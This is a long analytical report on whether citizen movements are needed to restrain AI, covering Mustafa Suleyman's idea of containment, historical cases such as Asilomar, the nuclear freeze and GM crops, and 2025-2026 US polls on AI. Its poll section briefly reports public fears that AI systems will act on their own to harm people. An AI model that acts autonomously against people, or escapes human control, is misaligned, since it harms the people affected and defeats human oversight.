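# Public movements as a force for AI restraint, 2023 to 2026

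## The 2023 claim that citizens must force containment

Public movements for AI restraint are the petitions, marches, local campaigns and electoral efforts through which citizens try to slow, limit or stop the development of artificial intelligence. Restraint can come from a legislature that passes binding law, meaning a statute, regulation or ordinance in force with penalties for breach. Pledges, international declarations and bills that never passed do not count as binding law. A company can also hold back a system voluntarily, though it may reverse that decision a month later. Or a town can refuse permission for a data centre, a large computing facility that runs AI. This stops that project, but the developer may build in the next county instead.

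Some campaigners want a pause, a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability. A pause imposed by law is called a moratorium. A pause would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others mainly oppose superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In the United States, all of these campaigners have to deal with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so Congress can undo what a campaign wins in a state legislature.

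One of the best-known arguments that such pressure is indispensable came from inside the industry.

### The book and its idea of containment

In *The Coming Wave* (September 2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue that AI and synthetic biology will spread worldwide as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that societies have no working plan for keeping control of them. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, stayed for a decade, and became a vice president at Google, which had bought DeepMind. When the book appeared, he was running Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded the year before. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher based in Britain. The book is written in the first person, with Suleyman as the narrator.

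The book calls what is missing "containment", which its glossary defines as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an extract from the chapter on containment, applies the term to any stage of development or deployment and includes the power to stop a technology from spreading in the first place. His PoliticsHome article for politicians ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, describes containment more simply as society keeping "a meaningful grip" on what it produces.

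Containment is much more than regulation. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, another extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) calls regulation essential but argues that it doesn't stop determined criminals or accidents, substitute for the money to be made from AI, or address governments' own strategic reasons for wanting it. These limits explain why the book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

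The final chapter proposes ten steps, arranged as concentric circles that widen from the laboratory to the whole of society. They are technical safety research, audits, the use of choke points (such as the supply of advanced chips) to gain time, critics who build the technology themselves, companies with a purpose besides profit, governments that can both build and regulate, international treaties, a culture of admitting failure, popular movements, and coherence among the other nine.

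### The ninth step

In the step on movements, Suleyman objects to a claim technologists like to make, that because "we" build technology, "we" can fix the problems it creates. He admits to saying it himself, but argues that "there is no functional 'we' here" and answers, "let's build one." Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs quote both remarks in *AI's Wave*, their review in Issues in Science and Technology.

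One line of summary, among the extracts in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, describes what this "we" would do to the other nine steps. The public should have a say at every level, and should "put pressure on each component and make it accountable". The ninth step therefore gives the people responsible for the other steps a reason to carry them out, rather than adding a new control over the technology. A laboratory would pay for safety work it might have skipped, a company would let auditors in, and a government would sign a treaty that went against some of its interests, because enough people would make trouble if they refused. The bluntest sentence in the step is "Change happens when people demand it". In a milder passage, which a reader copied out for LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, neither technologists nor governments will solve the problem alone, but together "we"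 might.

*The Coming Wave* attributes large social changes to people who deliberately set out to establish new norms. In conversation, Suleyman's favoured precedent is climate change. When Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, asked him what individuals could do, he replied that containment would work only when everyone got involved, "building a global movement behind containment". He said the meaningful response to climate change started only when ordinary people made it a priority, which forced companies and governments to act on a problem they would otherwise have ignored.

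Climate is an awkward model, though. The book describes decarbonisation as perhaps the most ambitious containment effort so far, yet counts it among those with "only a shaky purchase". Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, observed that climate policy advances unevenly as politics shift. If AI follows that pattern, a mass movement will win partial restraint late and have to keep defending it.

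Suleyman wants only certain kinds of movement. He told Heuer that a main purpose of the book was to remove the need for a neo-Luddite revolt, and he urged critics to get involved from the inside. The book warns that trying to ban new technologies is also dangerous, because stagnant societies tend to be unstable. A crowd that shouts down a data centre proposal at a planning meeting is exerting citizen pressure, but probably not the kind he was asking for.

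### Suleyman at Microsoft

Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024 to lead Microsoft AI, its new consumer AI unit. The interview with Heuer appeared two months later, so his plainest statement about a global movement dates from his time as an executive at a company that such a movement would have to pressure. He said that getting a firm to say no at times to "relentless proliferation" had been "incredibly difficult to push within established companies".

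He has been lukewarm about pauses. In the book, he values delay as a way to buy time for safety work, legislation and alliances. He takes a harder line in the extracts on LibraryThing, which call autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, "boundaries we should not cross". But he also wrote that nobody could credibly put AI back in the box, and the version of the ten steps that accompanies the 2024 interview ends with advice against relying too much on delay.

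By November 2025 Microsoft was openly pursuing superintelligence. Suleyman called this aim "humanist superintelligence", which he describes on his website as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This is a developer's promise about design, so any restraint it brings is voluntary. An article hosted by the Spanish broadcaster Movistar Plus+ (2025) reports one industry watcher's suspicion that the promise may conflict with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

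His tone about control has also changed. In 2023 he wrote that the makers of a technology quickly lose control over the path it takes. In a later interview with Marina Mogilko, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that AI had become easier to shape and control. The two remarks are compatible, since a maker can control how a model behaves without controlling its effects on the world. But people who believe the second remark have less reason to organise.

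In February 2026 he gave the *Financial Times* a forecast about office work, naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. A University of Technology Sydney column (UTS, 2026) put his predicted date at nine to fifteen months away as of late May and treated the forecast as hype. It noted that he had warned others against overhyping AI ten days before the interview aired. Even if it is hype, such a forecast may do more to stir up ordinary people than anything in the ninth step, because it implies that their own jobs are at stake.

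### Two readings of the claim

The claim that citizens must force containment can mean that no restraint happens without citizen pressure or, more weakly, that such pressure makes restraint more likely.

Suleyman's use of "only" in the 2024 interview points to the strong reading. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, an Effective Altruism Forum post promoting a book about AI, another writer similarly argues that the people in charge will not do what is necessary "unless enough of us demand it of them". Elsewhere, however, Suleyman leaves the problem to technologists "more than anyone else", and his article before the British summit addressed policymakers without mentioning a movement.

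The strong reading of this claim would be false if a government or company had adopted even one real limit on AI when hardly anyone outside was asking for it. *The Coming Wave* offers a possible example. Its main example of a choke point is the American export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips, which it describes as an attack in a contest between two states, with no role for voters. The book likewise attributes the containment of nuclear weapons to the policy of the nuclear powers and the difficulty and expense of building a bomb. Suleyman also poses nine questions for judging how containable a technology is, covering such matters as its price, its military value and whether safe substitutes exist, and none of them concerns public opinion.

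A defender could narrow the claim to say that a movement may be needed for self-restraint, where a state or a company gives up something valuable of its own. Export controls are different because they restrain a rival, and governments seldom need protests to persuade them to do that. The narrower claim is more plausible, and evidence can still refute it, provided that "pressure" means something an observer could have seen before the decision, such as polls, petitions, protests or votes. If an official's private hunch about the public mood also counts, any act of restraint can be attributed to citizen pressure, and no evidence could refute the claim.

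Suleyman could also reply that his claim was about containment, meaning the whole interlocking system, so a single statute passed without a public movement behind it would not refute him. But no country has containment in that full sense, so only particular restraints can be examined.

The weak reading is that public pressure makes restraint more likely, so no number of individual exceptions would refute it. Evidence against it would be that restraint was no more common in places and years with strong pressure than in quiet ones, or was less common because the campaigns had provoked richer opponents. It would also count against the reading if decisions regularly came before the campaigns. These comparisons are easy to get wrong, since one frightening incident can alarm voters and ministers in the same week, and they will then appear to move together even though neither is influencing the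 other. Local decisions about data centres are better suited to these comparisons than national laws on frontier AI, because many councils face such decisions separately, while any country will pass only a few such laws.

### From concern to law

Several reviewers thought the ten steps were the weakest part of the book. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain reviewing *The Coming Wave* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, called most if not all of them "grandiose and largely unattainable", citing bureaucracy and cost. Mitcham and Fuchs called many of the proposals naive and noted that the "we" who must act shifts from the authors to engineers to the West to all humanity.

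The strongest objection to the ninth step comes from an obscure, anonymous and undated review, Prometheus Root's *The Coming Wave*, which finds mass movements correct as an aspiration but "underspecified" as a mechanism. This is nearly right, though the book does propose citizen assemblies to bring more people into the conversation. An assembly can tell a minister what a group of well-informed citizens would like, but it gives the minister no particular reason to do it.

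In his review in Diplomatic Courier, Huminski borrows from the columnist Simon Kuper four stages by which democracies come to terms with a problem: a few experts notice it, an ignorant public debate follows, the debate slowly improves, and a majority agrees on what to do. Kuper placed AI at the second stage in 2023. Huminski adds that reaching the fourth stage does not guarantee action.

The most likely path from public concern to AI restraint runs through organisation, salience, votes or other pressure on decision-makers, law, and finally enforcement. People can express concern in seconds by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Organisation turns some worried people into groups with members, money and a definite demand. Those groups then try to raise salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take on it. A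 voter can favour strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate on the price of petrol, and the candidate can then safely ignore that voter's view on AI. Politicians have a reason to act only when some voters would switch candidates over AI, or when campaigners can hurt them in another way, through delay or bad publicity. Even then, a bill has to get through a legislature despite opposition, and in the American states it has to survive federal preemption. A regulator then needs the staff and the nerve to punish a very large company.

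A chain like this can fail even when most of its links are fairly strong. If concern already exists, and each of the five later links has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous one has held, the chance of an enforced law is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic explains how large majorities in polls can coexist with very few statutes without any conspiracy.

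There are also shortcuts. A company may give way to its own staff or customers before any legislature acts, and a county board can block a data centre in one evening when thirty angry residents attend. These routes skip the hardest links, so their results are easier to reverse or to avoid by moving elsewhere. The following sections first examine whether earlier technologies needed a movement at all, then take the links in turn. They use polls for concern and salience, open letters and protest for organisation, data centre votes and elections for the costs, and the legal record for law and enforcement.

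## Whether earlier restraints on technology needed a mass movement

Suleyman argues partly from history, so earlier technologies are one way to test his claim. Three of the five cases below involved large public campaigns. In the other two, restraint came mainly from scientists, officials and companies. Five hand-picked cases are not enough to establish how often movements succeed, but they can show whether restraint ever came without one and how the campaigns that won something went about it.

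| Case | Demand | Size of the movement | Time to an outcome | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hold back risky experiments until safeguards exist | None at first; about 150 people at the main meeting | 2 years to federal guidelines | Only as a condition of federal grants |
| Ozone layer, 1974 | Cut the chemicals that destroy ozone | Consumers and environmental groups, no mass marches | 13 years to the Montreal Protocol | Yes, a treaty |
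| US nuclear freeze, 1980 | A joint US-Soviet halt to new nuclear weapons | Nearly a million marchers; 18 million people voted on it | 3 years to a House resolution, 7 to a treaty | Resolution no, treaty yes |
| Nuclear power, 1970s | No new plants | Tens of thousands at single sites | Over 2 years to a licensing halt in West Germany; never in France | In some countries |
| Modified crops in Europe, 1996 | Keep them out of fields and food | A small activist core, many sympathetic shoppers | About 3 years to a stop on approvals | Informal at first, law later |

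Treaties are hard to classify under a definition of binding law that requires penalties. They bind states under international law, but few penalize states that violate them. The Montreal Protocol came closer than most to meeting this definition because it restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

### Restraint without marches

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from two distinct sources. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. The following February some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards. They included 16 journalists, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,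 turned many of the Asilomar principles into rules. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear.

No public campaign had asked for any of this. Few people had to stop, many of them knew one another, and they lost little by waiting. They also depended on the same funder, which could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. This gave the guidelines some force without an act of Congress, although they remained voluntary for private companies.

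Public opposition arrived later. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a heated, televised meeting about banning all such research. The council chose a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of ordinary residents for advice. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance, the only binding law in this episode, that let the work continue under extra safeguards.

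The scientists' reasons for holding back are still disputed. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The Center for Genetics and Society regards the Asilomar conference as a near-mythic precedent whose approach may win the public's acquiescence. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* reports a more cynical view, that a small and powerful interest group was promoting itself, and the opposite complaint, that the scientists frightened people for nothing. The scientists may also have hoped to prevent legislation, a risk that Katja Grace discusses in a case study of the meeting. But even if they worried that Congress might one day pass a law, there was no campaign for one in 1974.

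The ozone case is less clear-cut. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosols, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits in 1986 and stood to sell the substitutes.

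In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave informed public opinion much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), traced each country's position largely to how much harm it expected and how much the cuts would cost. Both accounts may be right if shoppers in the 1970s pushed companies to look for substitutes, because that search would have made the cuts cheaper by 1987. The protocol therefore shows that a binding treaty can be reached without a mass movement, though it may still need public pressure.

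### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the founding appeal of the nuclear freeze campaign, and peace groups published it in April 1980. The appeal asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several of those groups had been asking the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to a halt if it applied to both sides.

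The proposed nuclear freeze had broad public support in the United States. Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it in March 1982, and that support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983. Nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

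The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as non-binding and largely symbolic. President Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the resolution left the two governments to decide when and how to stop. A week after the vote, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40, as Voteview also records. Voters re-elected Reagan in 1984, and the two superpowers never negotiated a freeze.

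That is a strong case for calling the campaign a failure, if the test is whether it got what it asked for. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House files to study how it lost. One aide advised adopting "freeze language" to win over part of the movement, and another warned against mocking people whose beliefs might be rooted in morality. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against missiles, which let him promise an escape from nuclear war without a freeze. Maar also blames the movement's popularity. Politicians found they could vote for a non-binding freeze and then for the MX missile without suffering politically for either vote.

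Maar and Wittner nevertheless count the campaign as effective because both look at what the administration did next. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the campaign as a serious partisan threat in the 1984 election. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The next year he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met leaders of the Western peace movement and credited antiwar groups with influencing his thinking. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. A treaty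 reducing long-range weapons followed in 1991.

Luke Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks this gives activists too much credit. Reagan's negotiators wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, not freeze them. The administration stationed hundreds of new ones in Western Europe over the movement's objections, then traded them away for the Soviet ones. On this account, a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given Reagan nothing to trade. The dates partly support Griffith, since Reagan proposed elimination in November 1981, before the American campaign's biggest year but after enormous marches in Western Europe. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of William Knoblauch's book, describes a third position, that antinuclear feeling affected the administration's behaviour without forcing Reagan into arms control against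 his will.

The evidence of the movement's influence is strongest for the change in tone, which came quickly and was accompanied by memos expressing worry. It is weaker for the treaties, because the movement was already shrinking when Gorbachev came to power, and without him there might have been no Soviet leader willing to sign. The closest thing to a binding version of the original demand came in 1992, when Congress cut off funding for nuclear tests. David Cortright, a veteran of the disarmament campaigns writing for the Kroc Institute (2025), credits a long campaign against testing. But by then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and testing had lost much of its purpose.

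The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises Wittner's larger claim that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in sixty years of nuclear restraint. This claim is close to Suleyman's "only", but the freeze alone is not enough evidence for it.

### Nuclear power and political opportunity

Opponents of nuclear power ran similar campaigns in many countries at about the same time, which makes their records easier to compare. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. By "political opportunity structure", its central idea, Kitschelt means the features of a political system that help or hinder a movement regardless of how well it campaigns.

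Hanspeter Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, explains that Kitschelt compared how states make decisions (input) and how they carry them out (output). A state is open if outsiders can influence its decisions through parties, legislatures or referendums, and strong if it can carry out what it has decided. France was closed and strong, so protesters could neither join the decision nor obstruct it afterwards. Sweden was open and strong, and could turn a demand into policy. The United States was open but weak, which gave opponents many places to cause delay. Kitschelt placed West Germany among the closed and weak states, where people shut out of the decision could still delay construction.

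Kriesi rates Germany as fairly open because it has a federal system and powerful courts. If two careful scholars can classify the same country in opposite ways, researchers risk choosing the classification after seeing the result.

Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tried to reduce that danger by scoring 18 countries on six institutional features. He compared the scores with the share of planned or existing reactors that each country gave up before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Across all 18, the openness of institutions made no significant difference. The most successful movements were in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had rather closed institutions. Openness mattered only when Kolb excluded the four countries where campaigners were trying to prevent a first nuclear programme. He attributes this to sunk costs. A government that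 has built nothing can change its mind at little cost, but one with reactors already running will defend them, and opponents then need courts and local authorities to obstruct it.

The size of the movement made no significant difference either. France had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements in Europe. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people protested at the Malville reactor site in July 1977, in a demonstration that ended in violence, but the government hardly changed its plans. Denmark's movement was only moderately strong, but in 1976 the prime minister learned from polls how unpopular nuclear power was and declared that it would need broad public support. Denmark never built a nuclear power plant. A split among the political parties was the best predictor of success in Kolb's figures. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, similarly finds that neither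 hostile public opinion nor sizeable protest was enough to change policy.

West Germany shows how a split among politicians could help a protest movement. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the next year violent clashes at Brokdorf put nuclear power on the national agenda. Both governing parties began to quarrel over it. In 1977 judges suspended work at several sites, and in the Brokdorf case the court asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Litigation permanently stopped only one plant, but the delays raised costs. One estimate that Kolb cites put German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, against 6.1 without the delays and new safety rules. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western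 Europe* also says that German opponents used the courts and the federal system to delay plants, and notes that protest was just as widespread in France.

Luck also played a part. Austria had finished building its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, when the governing party called a referendum it expected to win. In November 1978, voters rejected the plant by 50.47 per cent to 49.53.

Kolb names James Jasper and Elizabeth Nichols among the scholars who have questioned whether protest caused the cutbacks in nuclear power. Nichols argued that American utilities abandoned reactors mainly for economic reasons. Kolb replies that politics caused some of the economic problems. He is probably right, but his measure cannot settle the question, because it counts a cancelled reactor as a success for the movement even if the utility had overestimated demand, as many had after the 1973 oil crisis.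 Protest delayed construction, and during the delay the case for building reactors collapsed.

### Modified crops and the supermarket

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops hardly needed the state at first. American ships began bringing modified soya to Europe in 1996. That same year, the British government's admission that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people was destroying trust in food regulators. By 1999 large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. European governments had by then informally stopped approving new GM crops, and they did not resume until 2004. Binding labelling rules followed in 2003, and since 2015 EU law has let member states ban GM cultivation on their own territory.

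Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), attribute the closing of these markets to a small group of activists who worked together across continents, shared a worldview that kept them committed, and exploited weaknesses in how the biotechnology industry was organised. They also recount that some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s. This was a mass movement only in a loose sense, since there were few organisers and most of their supporters did no more than buy different food.

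Gregory Graff and David Zilberman gave the activists less credit in *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (2004). European chemical companies lagged behind their American rivals in GM seeds and sold pesticides that those seeds threatened to replace, so they may have benefited from restrictions. If so, the activists faced unusually weak opposition from industry. Their success was also limited, because Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which shoppers do not see and for which substitutes would have cost farmers more.

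### Four routes and what each needed

Market refusal could begin without help from the state, but shoppers had to be able to tell the products apart and retailers needed something else to sell. Both conditions held for GM food and aerosols. They hold less well for AI when a bank or hospital buys the system and the customer never learns which model handled the request.

Local obstruction needs a fixed site, a permit that somebody can withhold, and a developer who loses money from delay. Nuclear plants met all three conditions. The MX missile met them in part, and Cortright credits protest with helping to defeat a plan to base it in Utah and Nevada. However, local obstruction works only against physical sites. It could stop a reactor from generating power but could not remove the knowledge of how to build one, and blocking a data centre likewise would not eliminate an AI model.

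A movement poses an electoral threat only if politicians believe that voters will act on the issue and at least one serious party is willing to take it up. Danish leaders gave way before voters had punished them in any election. In the United States, the threat was real enough in 1982 for the White House to organise against it, but by 1984 the Democratic candidate had not made arms control a defining issue and the threat had passed. No such threat developed in France, because the large parties argued over who should own the nuclear industry, which left little room to debate whether the country should have one.

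The last route, a changed negotiating climate, is the hardest to prove and perhaps the most important for a technology over which states compete. Protest can make a leader want talks or make holding them safer, but it cannot make the rival state willing to negotiate. The freeze campaign had to wait five years for Gorbachev, and most of the marchers had stopped protesting by the time he took power.

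### What the cases imply for the 2023 claim

Asilomar contradicts the strong reading, that no restraint happens without citizen pressure. It also contradicts the narrower reading, that people give up something of their own only under such pressure, because the biologists were restraining themselves. But they gave up little, and only for a short time. The Montreal Protocol required more, and countries accepted it once substitutes were in sight. In none of the five cases did a powerful industry or state accept a restraint that required a major sacrifice, with no good substitute, while the public was quiet. A defender of Suleyman could argue that restraints of this kind need public pressure, and frontier AI fits the conditions fairly well: companies have invested heavily in it, governments want it for strategic reasons, and nobody has an obvious replacement. However, five cases are too few to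 establish such a rule.

The cases fit the weak reading better, but they also qualify it. Public pressure made restraint more likely where elites were divided, a retailer was nervous or a court was willing to listen. Where those conditions were missing, as in France, tens of thousands of extra marchers made little visible difference. Later research on the measured effects of protest is also relevant, but the number of marchers already seems a poor guide to what a movement will win.

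Kriesi distinguishes between reactive success, in which a movement prevents something new, and proactive success, in which it makes the state do something new. Reactive success is fairly common in states that are easy to obstruct. Proactive success is very difficult in any state, because a government strong enough to carry out a movement's demands is also strong enough to refuse them. The movements in these cases were much better at stopping reactors than at creating inspectorates. Kriesi's distinction is awkward for the ten steps in *The Coming Wave*, because most of what Suleyman wants from citizens requires proactive success: audits, safety research, treaties and competent regulators.

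## What polls show the public wants, and how strongly

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control, but hardly any of them named AI as the country's biggest issue. Both findings are relevant to Suleyman's claim that citizens must force containment.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who said "too quickly" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

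The Associated Press story on the poll, published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports that about 8 in 10 respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with around half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

Respondents rated these goals separately, without having to choose between them, so the ratings show little about what people would give up for human control. The ranking is still informative. President Trump had argued against a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, but competition with China drew the least support of the goals in the story.

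Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Twenty-three per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither could do a good job. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

A second national poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, came out ten days before AP-NORC's fieldwork ended. It reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

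The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey's summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

### The trend since 2023

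Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It was 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent again in June 2026, when Pew questioned 3,488 adults.

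General unease about AI jumped in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and has barely changed since. The first widely reported warnings from AI scientists came in the same months, so Pew's figures don't show how much of the jump was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT. The figures do count against the idea that three years of campaigning steadily turned the country against AI.

Worries about specific effects of AI grew. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. The share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose less, from 69 to 74 per cent. Feelings also became stronger. According to Rutgers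 University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

However, attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026, according to Semafor's report on a poll by Gallup and Bentley University. Nearly 4 in 10 adults said in 2026 that AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

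### Polls by advocates of restraint

Some of the most striking figures come from organisations that want AI restrained. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, released a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm's presentation of the results, shows that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Because the two shares total well over 100%, at least a third of respondents must have supported both.

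The firm also asked about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. Sixty-four per cent of adults said that it should never be developed, or only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. That figure includes the 30 per cent who chose "never". Another 16 per cent were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 per cent fell in between.

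FLI's publicity appears to overstate the results. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark's figure appears to count everyone outside the 5 per cent as an opponent, including people with mixed views and some who had no objection to normal commercial development.

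Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It said that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman systems to take perhaps only months or weeks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The survey therefore measured what people think after a short introduction to the subject, and they may sincerely hold those opinions but forget them by election day.

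Eighty-three per cent of respondents also called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64 per cent called the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. People who scored well on a quiz about current AI capabilities worried more about the dangers. Among them, 79 per cent counted possible human extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. This is evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance of it.

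The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent preferred a statement favouring human control and accountability, while 10 per cent preferred one favouring fast development with light rules. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely, and 9 per cent disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, which, like FLI, favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters that June. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

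### How wording changes the result

FLI's 80 per cent depended partly on what each statement included. The first described AI that serves people, with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and legal responsibility for companies. The second described fast progress, no heavy rules and markets deciding what works. A voter who cared only about children had a reason to choose the first. The second did not mention any cures, jobs or lower prices that fast progress might bring.

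Other pollsters included a downside of caution in their questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that set careful development against staying ahead of China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a poll whose wording included delayed breakthroughs. Rutgers asked directly about regulation and set potential risks against innovation.

| Poll | Cautious option | Permissive option | Result, % |
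|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Humans in charge, children protected, companies accountable | Fast progress, no heavy rules, markets decide | 80 to 10 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slow development that gets it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Quick development, even with mistakes | 77 to 23 |
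| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of potential risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59 to 25 |

Roughly four-fifths of respondents in the Fox News and Axios polls chose caution even though the questions mentioned its downsides. This suggests that support doesn't collapse when pollsters mention them, contrary to what sceptics often suspect. But neither question mentioned a downside that would affect respondents personally, such as a longer wait for a medicine they needed. The Axios question also favoured caution by describing the slow option as getting AI right and the fast one as making mistakes. Support was lower when Rutgers used the word "strictly" and offered innovation as the alternative.

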